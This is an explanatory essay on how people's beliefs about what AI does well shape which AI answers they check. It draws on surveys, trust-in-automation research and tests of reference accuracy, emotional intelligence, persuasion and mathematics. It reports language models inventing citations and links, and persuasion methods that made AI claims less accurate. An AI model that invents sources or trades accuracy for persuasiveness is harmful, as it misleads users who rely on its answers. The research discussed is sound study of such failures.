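# How people's beliefs about what AI does well affect their checking of its answers

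## Why trusting AI the right amount is not enough to catch its errors

People who use AI systems such as chatbots, translation tools and coding assistants often have to decide whether to check an answer. Checking means taking any step to find out whether the answer is right before relying on it, such as redoing a sum on a calculator, opening a cited article or asking a colleague who knows the subject. These steps take time, and a chatbot can produce answers far faster than anyone can verify them, so users can check only some of the answers they get. Researchers who study this checking have borrowed much from older work on pilots and plant operators who supervise automatic equipment, and they have often asked whether people trust the technology too much or too little. The amount of trust matters, but a user who trusts an AI system exactly the right amount overall can still miss most of its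 errors by checking the wrong answers.

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 online participants passages of spoken French with a sentence-by-sentence machine translation into English, and a multiple-choice question about each passage. A separate program read the English text and picked the answer. Participants could only request a professional re-translation of any sentence they distrusted. A correct answer earned 12 points if they requested none, nine if they requested one sentence in four, six if they requested two, and nothing if they requested them all. They lost six points if they missed the sentence that caused the program to answer wrongly. The best strategy was to find the faulty sentence, usually just one, and request only that. Participants with only basic French tended to request more sentences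 to avoid the penalty, and their scores gradually fell. There were only 13 of them, so this is at most a hint, but it illustrates a common problem, which is that people who know a tool makes errors but don't know where can only be cautious everywhere.

### Mental models, capability profiles and reliance

Those participants lacked a good mental model of the translator. A mental model is a person's working beliefs about how a system behaves and where it succeeds or fails. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) notes that psychologists regard such models as partial, changeable and sometimes wrong. They distinguish a functional model (how to use the system) from a structural one (how it works inside).

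To catch an AI's errors, people need to know where it fails, and they may not learn that from an explanation of how it works. Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that occasionally made suggestions with planted spelling and grammar mistakes. Half had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half had also learned how it works. The second group understood the assistant better but produced letters with more grammatical errors. The result is fragile, since a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, but it doesn't support the assumption that teaching people how an AI works will make them good at catching its mistakes.

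A user's mental model of an AI system should match the system's capability profile, meaning its measured success rates across different kinds of task. An overall average is a poor substitute. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note that the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known American school mathematics competition, but that this score does little to predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one that is plainly very easy or very hard. They propose rating a system's abilities and a task's demands on the same 18 scales. A system at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities should then fail a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task needs more of the second ability than the system has. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will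 perform on unseen tasks* (2026) compares the resulting profile to a fingerprint.

Zhou and colleagues score underlying abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, whereas a simpler capability profile lists success rates by task. With either method, an average can hide a serious weakness. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran four AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork. One model got 93% of all items right but only 32% of those that involved reconciling account balances. A user who trusted that model at 93% would have been right on average but would have trusted its reconciliations far too much.

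Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right, and in everyday use it also covers the milder problem of wasting effort on checking output that is rarely wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines both terms by whether the answer was right and whether the person accepted or corrected it. One user can therefore show both, by checking reliable answers too much and accepting unreliable ones unchecked.

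Automation bias is a tendency rather than an outcome. People with this bias follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence, so they may act on bad advice or overlook a problem the aid did not flag. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it affects both experts and novices, and attention plays a central part. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias, because a user who weighs the evidence sensibly but is mistaken about where the tool is weak will also accept wrong answers.

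### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The vocabulary for well-placed trust comes largely from *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See (2004). It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a device and still lack the time to set it up, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

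Lee and See then set out three properties of appropriate trust. One is calibration, the match between how much a person trusts a system and how capable the system is. Trusting a system more than its capability warrants is overtrust, which leads to misuse, while trusting it less is distrust, which leads people to avoid a useful tool.

Resolution is how closely a person's trust rises and falls with real differences in reliability. A user might expect a chatbot to be right 85% to 90% of the time on any request, when its true success rate ranges from 50% on some requests to 99% on others. That user's trust might be right on average, but it has poor resolution because it varies much less than the chatbot's reliability does.

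Trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts a system's functions to different degrees, for example its translations more than its legal citations, and low functional specificity when the person has one opinion of the whole system. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, which is high when trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment and situation to situation, and low when it follows only long-run changes. One of their examples of misplaced trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and became much less trustworthy than it had been. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A chatbot user faces a milder version of this problem whenever the assistant answers from memory a question that it would normally answer by searching the web.

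Some evidence suggests that people's general level of trust in automation is a poor predictor of whether they catch its failures. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%, which the researchers had not expected. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate further, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

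The same distinction appears in professional rules. The American Bar Association advises lawyers that the right amount of review depends on the AI tool and the task. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, identifies this as the same idea as functional specificity. To follow the advice, a lawyer must know which tasks the tool does well and which it does poorly.

### When a check is worth making

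How much a given check is worth depends on four quantities. A check pays when

p × L × d > c

where p is the user's believed chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss if an error goes unnoticed, d is the chance that the check finds an error that is there, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, expects a missed error to waste an hour, and has a check that catches four errors in five. The check saves 0.05 × 60 × 0.8 = 2.4 minutes on average. It is worth doing if it takes one minute and not if it takes five.

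The rule is useful because it separates the reasons a check might not happen or might fail, even though people don't do this calculation before opening a cited article. Formal models of checking have the same structure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who weighs the effort of verifying against the chance of an AI error multiplied by the chance of detecting it and the net gain from correcting it. Williams, writing about law, divides the risk of failure into its frequency (p), its severity (L) and the chance that someone catches it before it does harm (d).

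The loss L may fall on someone other than the person who decides whether to check. Huang and colleagues assume that an employer usually has more at stake than the worker, and they show that even a rational, unbiased worker may then hand tasks to the AI and check its output too little to serve the employer's interests.

The detection chance d depends on the kind of error. A search in the right database will usually expose a fabricated reference, meaning a citation to a work that does not exist. But Williams argues that no amount of reviewing a legal draft can reliably reveal that it omits an important precedent, because the only way to discover the omission is to redo the research that the tool was supposed to do. For such omissions, even a careful read-through has a d close to zero.

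The difficulty of checking a claim, c, varies from person to person. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes how patchy internet access, expensive mobile data and paywalled journals make the same claim slower and harder to verify for some users than for others.

That leaves p, the only one of the four that is directly a belief about how often the AI goes wrong. Users rarely know it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes a case where a reader needs an average of five minutes to find an error if there is one and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. At the start of the search, the reader finds an existing error at a rate of one-fifth per minute, and each find saves 590 minutes. Another minute of looking is therefore worthwhile when p × 590 × 1/5 is more than 1, that is, when p is above about 0.85%. To establish with 95% confidence that a tool errs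 less often than that, the reader would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors in any of them. Few everyday users will ever do this, so they go by their mental model.

The tool itself could help users decide what to check. In Ahuja's tests, a reviewer had no basis for checking less than everything when a tool gave no indication of its confidence. When Ahuja required the tools to cite their sources and state a confidence for each item, a reviewer could skip about half the output and keep the remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. Everyday users who get no such signal still don't check everything. They choose what to check on some other basis, which may well be their beliefs about the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

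### A worked example of misdirected checks

In an invented example, a user has 100 answers from an AI system, 50 sums and 50 references, and has time to check 30. Each check takes the same time and finds any error in the answer, and every missed error does the same harm. L, d and c are therefore the same for every answer, so where the checks should go depends only on p.

| | Sums | References |
|---|---|---|
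| Number of answers | 50 | 50 |
| Share the user believes to be wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Share that is in fact wrong | 2% | 20% |
| Errors that 30 checks would find, on average | 0.6 | 6 |

The user expects ten wrong sums and one wrong reference in 100 answers, or 11 errors in total. The AI actually gets one sum and ten references wrong. The total is the same, so the user's average trust is exactly right. But the user acts sensibly on these beliefs and uses all 30 checks on sums, which finds 0.6 errors on average and leaves 10.4. The same 30 checks on references would have found six on average.

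A user with no opinion about sums and references would have done better, finding 3.3 errors on average by checking 30 of the 100 answers at random. In Lee and See's terms, the invented user's trust is perfectly calibrated overall but varies between the two functions in the wrong direction, which is worse than having no resolution.

If this user became twice as suspicious, and expected 40% of sums and 4% of references to be wrong, they would still use all 30 checks on sums. Doing more checks would help only a little. With 60 checks, the user would check all 50 sums and ten references and find three errors on average, half as many as 30 well-chosen checks would find.

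The result also holds without a limit on the number of checks. Lijo derives a formula for the time lost to a wrong belief when the worker can search for as long as seems worthwhile. If the true error rate is m times the believed one, the loss per task is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes, where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. The formula applies when both the true and the believed rate are high enough to make some checking worthwhile. With Lijo's values from above, the invented user loses 33.5 minutes on each reference (m = 10) by checking too little, and 7 minutes on each sum (m = 0.1) by checking too much. The two mistakes cancel out in the user's average level of trust, but the user still loses about 20 minutes per answer on average. The exact losses depend on the assumed κ of five minutes, but they are never negative.

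Lijo also tested the effect of a false p on an AI reviewer that was checking another AI's drafts. When Lijo told it that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Because the reviewer was an AI that had been told its costs, the experiment demonstrates the logic of the rule but provides little evidence of how people behave.

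If a survey asked the invented user how often the AI is wrong, the answer would be "11%", which would reveal no problem. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, criticise much of the empirical work for measuring trust as a single overall rating. They argue that safe use depends on recognising when reliability is high or low and adapting to it, not on shifting the average level of trust. In their own study, 418 people in the United Kingdom judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions one case at a time, so each judgement could be compared with how the AI had performed on the cases that person saw.

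There are three main explanations for why users miss AI errors. The belief explanation is that people are wrong about where AI fails, so they underestimate the chance of error in the answers that most need checking. The effort explanation is that people let errors through because checking takes time and attention. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in five experiments with 731 participants that overreliance changed with the effort required and the reward on offer. The presentation explanation is that fluent, confident or polished answers look right, so users either see no reason to check them or mistake a quick read-through for a check.

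## What people think AI does well, and what tests show

The belief explanation only works if people are wrong about where AI fails. Surveys and experiments, most of them American, suggest fairly clearly that people believe machines are good with facts and figures and poor with feelings. Tests of recent AI models don't fit this belief well. Many models invent references when they can't search the web, and even when they can, some of their links lead to pages that probably never existed. AI has also beaten people on some tests of emotional understanding and persuasion. Mathematics is harder to judge because the most impressive results come from competition and research problems, and these are weak evidence of how well AI does everyday sums.

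### Beliefs older than chatbots

People had firm ideas about what machines do well long before chatbots existed. Communication researchers call one of these ideas the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut of assuming that a machine performs better than a person would. For example, someone might assume that a news story is free of political bias because a computer selected it. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed seven questions that measure how strongly a person relies on this shortcut. They also identified six groups of labels for machines: expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. Someone who sees a machine as expert and fair but rigid might expect it to be good at working out a tax bill but bad at comforting a friend.

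Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argue in *Let the Machine Decide* that people are reluctant to use algorithms because they believe machines share humans' logic but lack their emotion and intuition. People therefore expect algorithms to do badly at subjective tasks, which depend on opinion or intuition, and well at objective ones, which involve measurable facts. In their studies, people considered algorithms better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, and worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

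Castelo and colleagues report four online lab studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) summarises one of the field studies, which used four Facebook adverts offering either dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, the click rate was 2.1% for the human advert and 0.5% for the algorithm advert. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, too close to count as a difference.

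In a lab experiment, such preferences changed easily. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the future value of a stock index. Those who read that prices depend on objective numerical indicators relied on it almost twice as much as those who read that prices depend on feelings and intuition (0.41 against 0.22 on the researchers' measure). The gap almost disappeared among participants who also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions (0.40 against 0.36). All four groups had the same forecasting task, so the differences came from how the researchers described the task and the algorithm.

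A click on an advert shows what appeals to someone, which may have little to do with accuracy. A person might think an algorithm would make good matches and still find the idea distasteful. The studies also predate conversational chatbots, but the same beliefs turn up in newer work. Mitts (2025), in *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria*, interviewed eight people and surveyed 1,515 about an AI model that answered questions on short videos, such as which cup hid an object after a shuffle. Participants thought that AI has perfect memory because it is a machine, that it takes things at face value, and that it has no feelings. They often assumed that the model's wrong answers were right, and when they disagreed with it they sometimes doubted their own judgement. They seemed to trust it for strengths they expected of a machine, such as not getting distracted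 and being able to process huge amounts of information.

### The chatbot as a database

Many people think that chatbots look up stored answers. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the published data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. But 45% thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a human in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the answer that the analysis counts as correct, that the chatbot guesses what words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing the guessing of words.

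The same poll asked about hallucination, the usual term for an AI system making things up. About half (51%) knew what it meant, while 21% thought that the AI "creates images in its mind" and 18% thought that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. The question is partly a test of vocabulary, because someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant knows that it makes things up even if they don't know the word.

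The option about guessing words is also incomplete. The first misconception in Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is that these models are "just autocomplete". A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. To produce text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. But the developer also trains the model further on examples and human preferences, and builds it into a product that may include a search engine, a calculator and stored files.

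Lin distinguishes three places where a chatbot can hold information. Parametric memory is what training has left in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Contextual memory is the text of the current conversation, and external memory is the documents and databases that the chatbot can open. People who think a chatbot looks everything up are treating parametric memory as external memory. They are roughly right when the chatbot searches the web and reads a page before answering, but wrong when it answers from its weights, and the two kinds of answer can look much the same.

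The other five misconceptions concern different mistakes:

- language models produce the average of the internet;
- they only memorise their training data;
- they remember everything about a user, or nothing;
- the training that makes them helpful and safe is a filter that someone could remove from a neutral core;
- they think like humans, or have no understanding at all.

Several of these beliefs lead people to underrate AI, and Lin sees signs of them in scientific publishers' policies. Some publishers state that AI is incapable of human creative and critical thinking. Lin would instead ask how reliable a particular system is at a particular task. Lin argues from examples and does not measure how many people hold each belief.

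Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students at a London university use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's web browser, to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend visit to a city. The participants drew on what they already believed about chatbots and web search. Many thought that the same question would get the same answer later as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed. They also found answers with citations more trustworthy, but didn't feel a need to check the citations.

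That expectation fits a database better than a language model. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of references generated by language models, measured how consistent the references were when researchers repeated a request. Real references had an average stability of 0.58 at best, and invented ones 0.23 at best. Getting different references the second time is therefore some evidence that they may be invented, but a user who thinks of the AI as a database has no reason to ask twice.

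Search engines now show AI summaries alongside ordinary results, which may make the two harder to tell apart. About half of Americans who have seen these summaries have at least some trust in them, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*.

### Perceived ability and acceptance

For the Anthropic Public Record, a survey by the company that makes the Claude chatbot (Anthropic, 2026), the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. For each of 14 workplace tasks, respondents rated how well an AI tool could perform it today and said how much AI involvement they would want in their own job. Research had the highest rating, with 75% considering AI at least as good as humans, and service and support had the lowest, at 44%.

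Anthropic counted the top three points of a five-point scale as "as good or better", so the 75% for research includes people who chose the middle of the scale. People who answered "don't know" or skipped the question stayed in the total, so not all of the other 56% on service and support think AI is worse than a person. "Research" can mean finding sources, reading them, summarising them or citing them, and AI may do some of these much better than others. The 31-point gap between research and service is far larger than the survey's sampling error of 0.6 points, and it fits the older beliefs about machines.

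On most tasks, a majority of respondents did not want AI involved in their own jobs. Even on the tasks where they rated AI highest, such as research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI involvement. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in five must think AI matches humans at research and still want none of it in their own work. Anthropic also found that people were more willing to accept AI on tasks where they thought it more capable, but a survey that measures acceptance can still be misleading about how capable people think AI is.

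The best-known American figures come from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a study for the Pew Research Center. In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 adults what role AI should play in various areas of life.

| Area | Share who want AI to play at least a small role |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% |
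| Developing new medicines | 66% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% |
| Providing mental health support | 46% |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 33% |

A further 73% thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% said the same of judging whether two people could fall in love. The pattern resembles the one in the dating adverts six years earlier. But people may oppose these uses even if they think AI would make no mistakes. A believer may think a chatbot knows scripture better than any priest and still want spiritual advice from a person, and someone may oppose AI in jury selection because they believe a citizen's fate should be decided by other citizens. People can also accept AI in weather forecasting because experts supervise it, without thinking that it is especially accurate.

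Expecting AI to have a good effect is different from thinking it is capable or accepting its use. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, and 17% expected one on mental health and well-being. Someone could expect AI to harm mental health because they think AI companions are too good at conversation. People rate AI higher for analytical work than for emotional work whether they are asked about ability, acceptance or impact. Perceived ability is the closest of the three to p in the checking rule, the user's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong.

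### References

References are a good test of the belief that AI is strong on facts, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. The most detailed recent test is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference in full. The models came out between March 2023 and May 2026, and none had web search. The researchers searched for every title in four indexes of academic literature and compared the journal, year and authors with the real record.

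Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% cited a paper that the researchers could not find in any index, and only 14.9% were correct in every detail. These figures include old and very small models, the worst of which invented 98.4% of its references. The five models released in 2026 did better, inventing 35.3% and getting 31.8% entirely right. In most of the remaining responses, the model either named a real paper but got some detail wrong, or declined to answer.

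| Model | Named a real paper with a working identifier | Correct in every detail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 48.1% |

The difference between the two columns comes mostly from errors in the author lists. When a model named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, named the authors correctly in only 28.7% of such references. The typical error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. A wrong co-author does less harm than an invented paper but is easy to miss, because a user who looks up the title will find the paper and may not check further.

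Claude Opus 4.8 invented 10.2% of references, the lowest rate of any model, because it declined 52.1% of the requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of the references. A user who saw only the overall rate would underestimate how often the references it gives are invented.

The test was probably harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a published fabrication, so there may have been no obvious real paper to cite. They also required full details, including an identifier, while an ordinary user might accept just a title. The error rates apply when a model has to name a specific source from memory, not to every reference a chatbot gives.

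That also makes it hard to say how much models have improved. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, were invented, compared with 18% for its successor GPT-4, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). The 35.3% for 2026 models isn't directly comparable with these figures, because Walters and Wilder asked for short literature reviews, in which a model can choose papers it is likely to cite correctly, while Topaz and colleagues asked for the source of a particular passage. In the newer test, the 2026 models clearly did better than the average of all 26 models.

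A model that is less likely to invent any one reference can still give users more invented references if it cites more sources. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models from three Chinese developers, released in 2025 and 2026, on research-level mathematics without internet access. The newer models cited far more sources, and the number of invented references per response rose in all four comparisons, several-fold in three of them, even where the share of references that were invented did not rise. The researchers conjecture that developers now train models to search for sources and cite them, and that the models continue to cite when they have no search tool. If so, models that are better trained to cite would depend more on having one.

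*GhostCite* found that the share of invented references rose steadily with the supposed year of publication, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025. Models cite old and famous papers most accurately. A student who tests a chatbot on a classic article and gets a perfect reference learns little about how accurately it will cite last year's research.

#### References with web search

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, but some of the links they give still don't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web links from ten AI systems, some with simple web search and others that carry out longer research and write reports. When a link was dead, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and counted the link as invented if they found none. By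 this measure, 3% to 13% of links had probably never existed. In total, 5% to 18% were dead, including links to real pages that had since gone offline.

A single report can contain many links, so even a low rate of invented links adds up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode gave about 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them were apparently invented, or about 15 per report. For OpenAI's equivalent, the rate was 3.5%. In a separate test of three 2025 models, the rate of dead links also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

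Web search probably reduces the number of invented sources a good deal, but the two sets of figures aren't enough to tell by how much. Topaz and colleagues counted references to papers, Rao and colleagues counted links to pages, and neither group compared the same model with and without search. Rao and colleagues would also have counted a real page as invented if the web archive had never copied it, although they argue that their method understates the problem overall. The newest models in the web-search tests are from late 2025.

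Both groups also left out the more important question of whether the source supports the claim. A link can lead to a real page that doesn't support it. The figures therefore cover only the errors a user could find by clicking the link, not those that require reading the page.

#### Invented references in courts and journals

Users have failed to catch invented references, with serious consequences. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge penalised a lawyer who had filed a brief containing court decisions made up by ChatGPT. The lawyer told the court that he had not thought ChatGPT could invent cases, a clear example of the belief that AI works like a database. Rao and colleagues also mention a paper with co-authors from Tsinghua University that was withdrawn from ICLR, a leading AI conference, after reviewers noticed AI-generated references. In an earlier audit of biomedical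 papers, Topaz and several of the same colleagues flagged thousands of references as suspected inventions, including 18 of the 30 in one paper on urinary surgery.

These cases show that authors, and sometimes editors and reviewers, miss invented references. They aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, because there is no record of the invented references that someone caught in time.

The 75% who rate AI highly at research may still be right, because research includes finding out about a subject, and AI can do that well. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, found that people learned as much about politics from talking to an AI system as from searching the web themselves. But it would be a mistake to assume that AI does every part of research well, including giving exact references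 from memory.

### Social reasoning and persuasion

People may well underrate AI on feelings, even if they overrate it on references. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. A typical question describes a situation and asks what the person in it is likely to feel, or which response would work best. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the same tests when psychologists first developed them.

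The result contradicts the idea that machines can't make sense of emotion, but multiple-choice questions are a narrow measure. Choosing the best of four replies is easier than thinking of one. A short written scene also contains everything needed for the answer, whereas a real friend may leave out the most important fact. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, so the test provides little evidence about the limits of current systems.

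Persuasion is a more practical test of social skill, because the other person has to respond. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those details, it did about as well as a human. The human debaters were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, few people who think of machines as literal and robotic would have predicted this result.

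Customer service, the task that Americans rated lowest, depends on more than social skill. An agent who understands why a customer is upset may still lack the authority to issue a refund. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports mixed evidence on service. AI assistance has made customer-service staff more productive, but in one study, adding AI to customer chats made the chats more efficient and substantially lowered customers' ratings. The payments company Klarna publicised a chatbot that it said could do the work of hundreds of agents, but later brought human workers back, stressing empathy and service quality. So the 44% figure may be a sensible judgement of the service customers experience, even if the belief behind it, that machines don't understand feelings, is out of date.

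#### Social skill and truth

None of these tests measures whether what the AI says is true. A chatbot, like a human debater, can win a debate with a false statistic. It might also answer a bereaved user with kind, well-judged words and then give the wrong deadline for claiming a benefit. The user can judge the kindness directly, but the deadline needs the same check as it would in a blunt reply.

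In experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). The AI persuaded people largely by supplying many facts and much evidence, and when it was pushed to supply more, it got more of them wrong.

In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, people who talked with an AI ended up about as well informed as people who had searched for themselves, which suggests that AI conversation isn't generally misleading. A socially skilled AI system may or may not be accurate, and a user can't infer one quality from the other. Someone who learns that AI is better with feelings than they thought should reconsider its advice on a difficult email to a colleague, but they have no reason to change how they check its dates, doses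 and quotations.

### Mathematics

Castelo and colleagues' participants thought algorithms were better than experts at data analysis, which was also among the tasks on which Americans rated AI most capable in 2025. But early language models were unreliable at arithmetic, even though people naturally expect computers to be good with numbers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on simple arithmetic that a pocket calculator can do without error. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only about 80% of three-digit additions, one in ten five-digit additions, and 29% of two-digit multiplications.

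This happened because GPT-3 predicted the digits of an answer the same way it predicted words, whereas a calculator carries out a fixed procedure. Short sums were common in its training text, but long ones were mostly new. Developers later trained models to work through problems in steps, and many products can now write and run a small program to do the calculation. As Lin would put it, the finished system can do things that predicting text would not suggest.

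By mid-2025, the best AI models were solving problems that few people can. In July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The models wrote full proofs in ordinary language, under the same time limit as the students.

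AI systems have also produced new mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and an automatic test selects the best ones to improve further. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

The old belief that machines are good with figures was false of chatbots for a time, but it is now true of the best models in advanced mathematics. A user who still distrusts AI's mathematics because of something they saw in 2023 has an outdated view of what these models can do.

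Success at the hardest competition problems doesn't guarantee success at everyday sums or at routine work such as the account reconciliations in Ahuja's tests. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, but a person who asks how much each of six friends owes after a holiday may forget to mention that one of them left early, or may paste in a receipt that the chatbot misreads. The free chatbot on someone's phone may also be weaker than an experimental model. We have no sound basis here for estimating a current error rate on everyday sums, so we can't say whether people who check them are being careful or wasting their time.

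A single answer can also depend on both a strong skill and a weak one. The models in *ResearchMath-14K* invented references while working on research-level mathematics. A mathematician who checked every line of the mathematics in such an answer but skipped the bibliography might find no errors and still accept references that don't exist.

### How beliefs compare with results

Overrating AI probably does more harm than underrating it. Qi and Wang built a mathematical model of a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project done with AI. If the worker overrates the AI, they withdraw effort too quickly, and over a certain range a more capable AI can then make the combined results worse. If they underrate it, they put too much effort into each project, so better AI still improves the results, but more slowly. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that overrating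 AI's references is more dangerous than underrating its tact.

The last column of the table below is an inference about what people would do if they acted on each belief. None of the tests in the third column recorded what users checked.

| Kind of answer | What people believe | What tests found | Likely checking mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| References without web search | 75% rate AI at least equal to humans at research (Anthropic); no figure for references alone | Five 2026 models invented 35.3% and got 31.8% fully right (Topaz and colleagues) | Accepting references unopened, or confirming the title and overlooking wrong authors |
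| Links from web search | Citations make answers more trustworthy (Seymour and colleagues, 20 people) | 3% to 13% of links probably never existed (Rao and colleagues); evidence missing for 2026 models and for whether pages support the claims | Treating the presence of a link as proof |
| Understanding feelings and persuading | Machines lack emotion and intuition (Castelo and colleagues) | Models averaged 81% on emotional intelligence tests, against 56% for people; GPT-4 with personal details about its opponents was more persuasive than human debaters | Rejecting or redoing good advice on tone and tact |
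| Customer service | 44% rate AI at least equal to humans (Anthropic) | Mixed: more efficient chats, lower customer ratings | Unclear |
| Facts stated in conversation | Evidence missing | People learned as much about politics as from web search (Luettgau and colleagues); methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate | Judging the facts by the quality of the conversation |
| Advanced mathematics | Algorithms beat experts at data analysis (Castelo and colleagues); evidence missing for mathematics itself | Experimental models solved five of six Olympiad problems in 2025 | Repeating sound calculations because early chatbots were bad at sums |
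| Everyday sums | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Unknown |

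## The view that wrong beliefs send checking to the wrong place

Suppose a chatbot writes a clear, accurate summary of a difficult immunology paper and lists five related articles. A person who could write that summary would almost certainly get the references right, because copying references is much easier than understanding immunology. A reader who judges the chatbot the same way will check the summary, if anything, and not the references. But the references may well be invented, as many were in the tests by Topaz and colleagues.

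The most persuasive version of the belief explanation is that careful readers with time to spare may still miss errors because they have reasoned sensibly from a wrong idea of what is difficult for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is hard or easy for a person is also hard or easy for an AI system. Several experiments support the claim that people judge AI this way, but whether this misleads them depends on the system and the task.

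In these experiments, the researchers recorded what people predicted an AI system would get right, which tasks they gave it, and whether they wanted to use it. None of the experiments measured checking, so any conclusion about which answers people would check is an inference.

### How one mistake changes expectations

Dreyfuss and Raux start from the way people judge one another. In their model, every agent (a person or machine doing a task) has a level of ability, and every task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Designers of standardised school tests use similar models to estimate pupils' ability.

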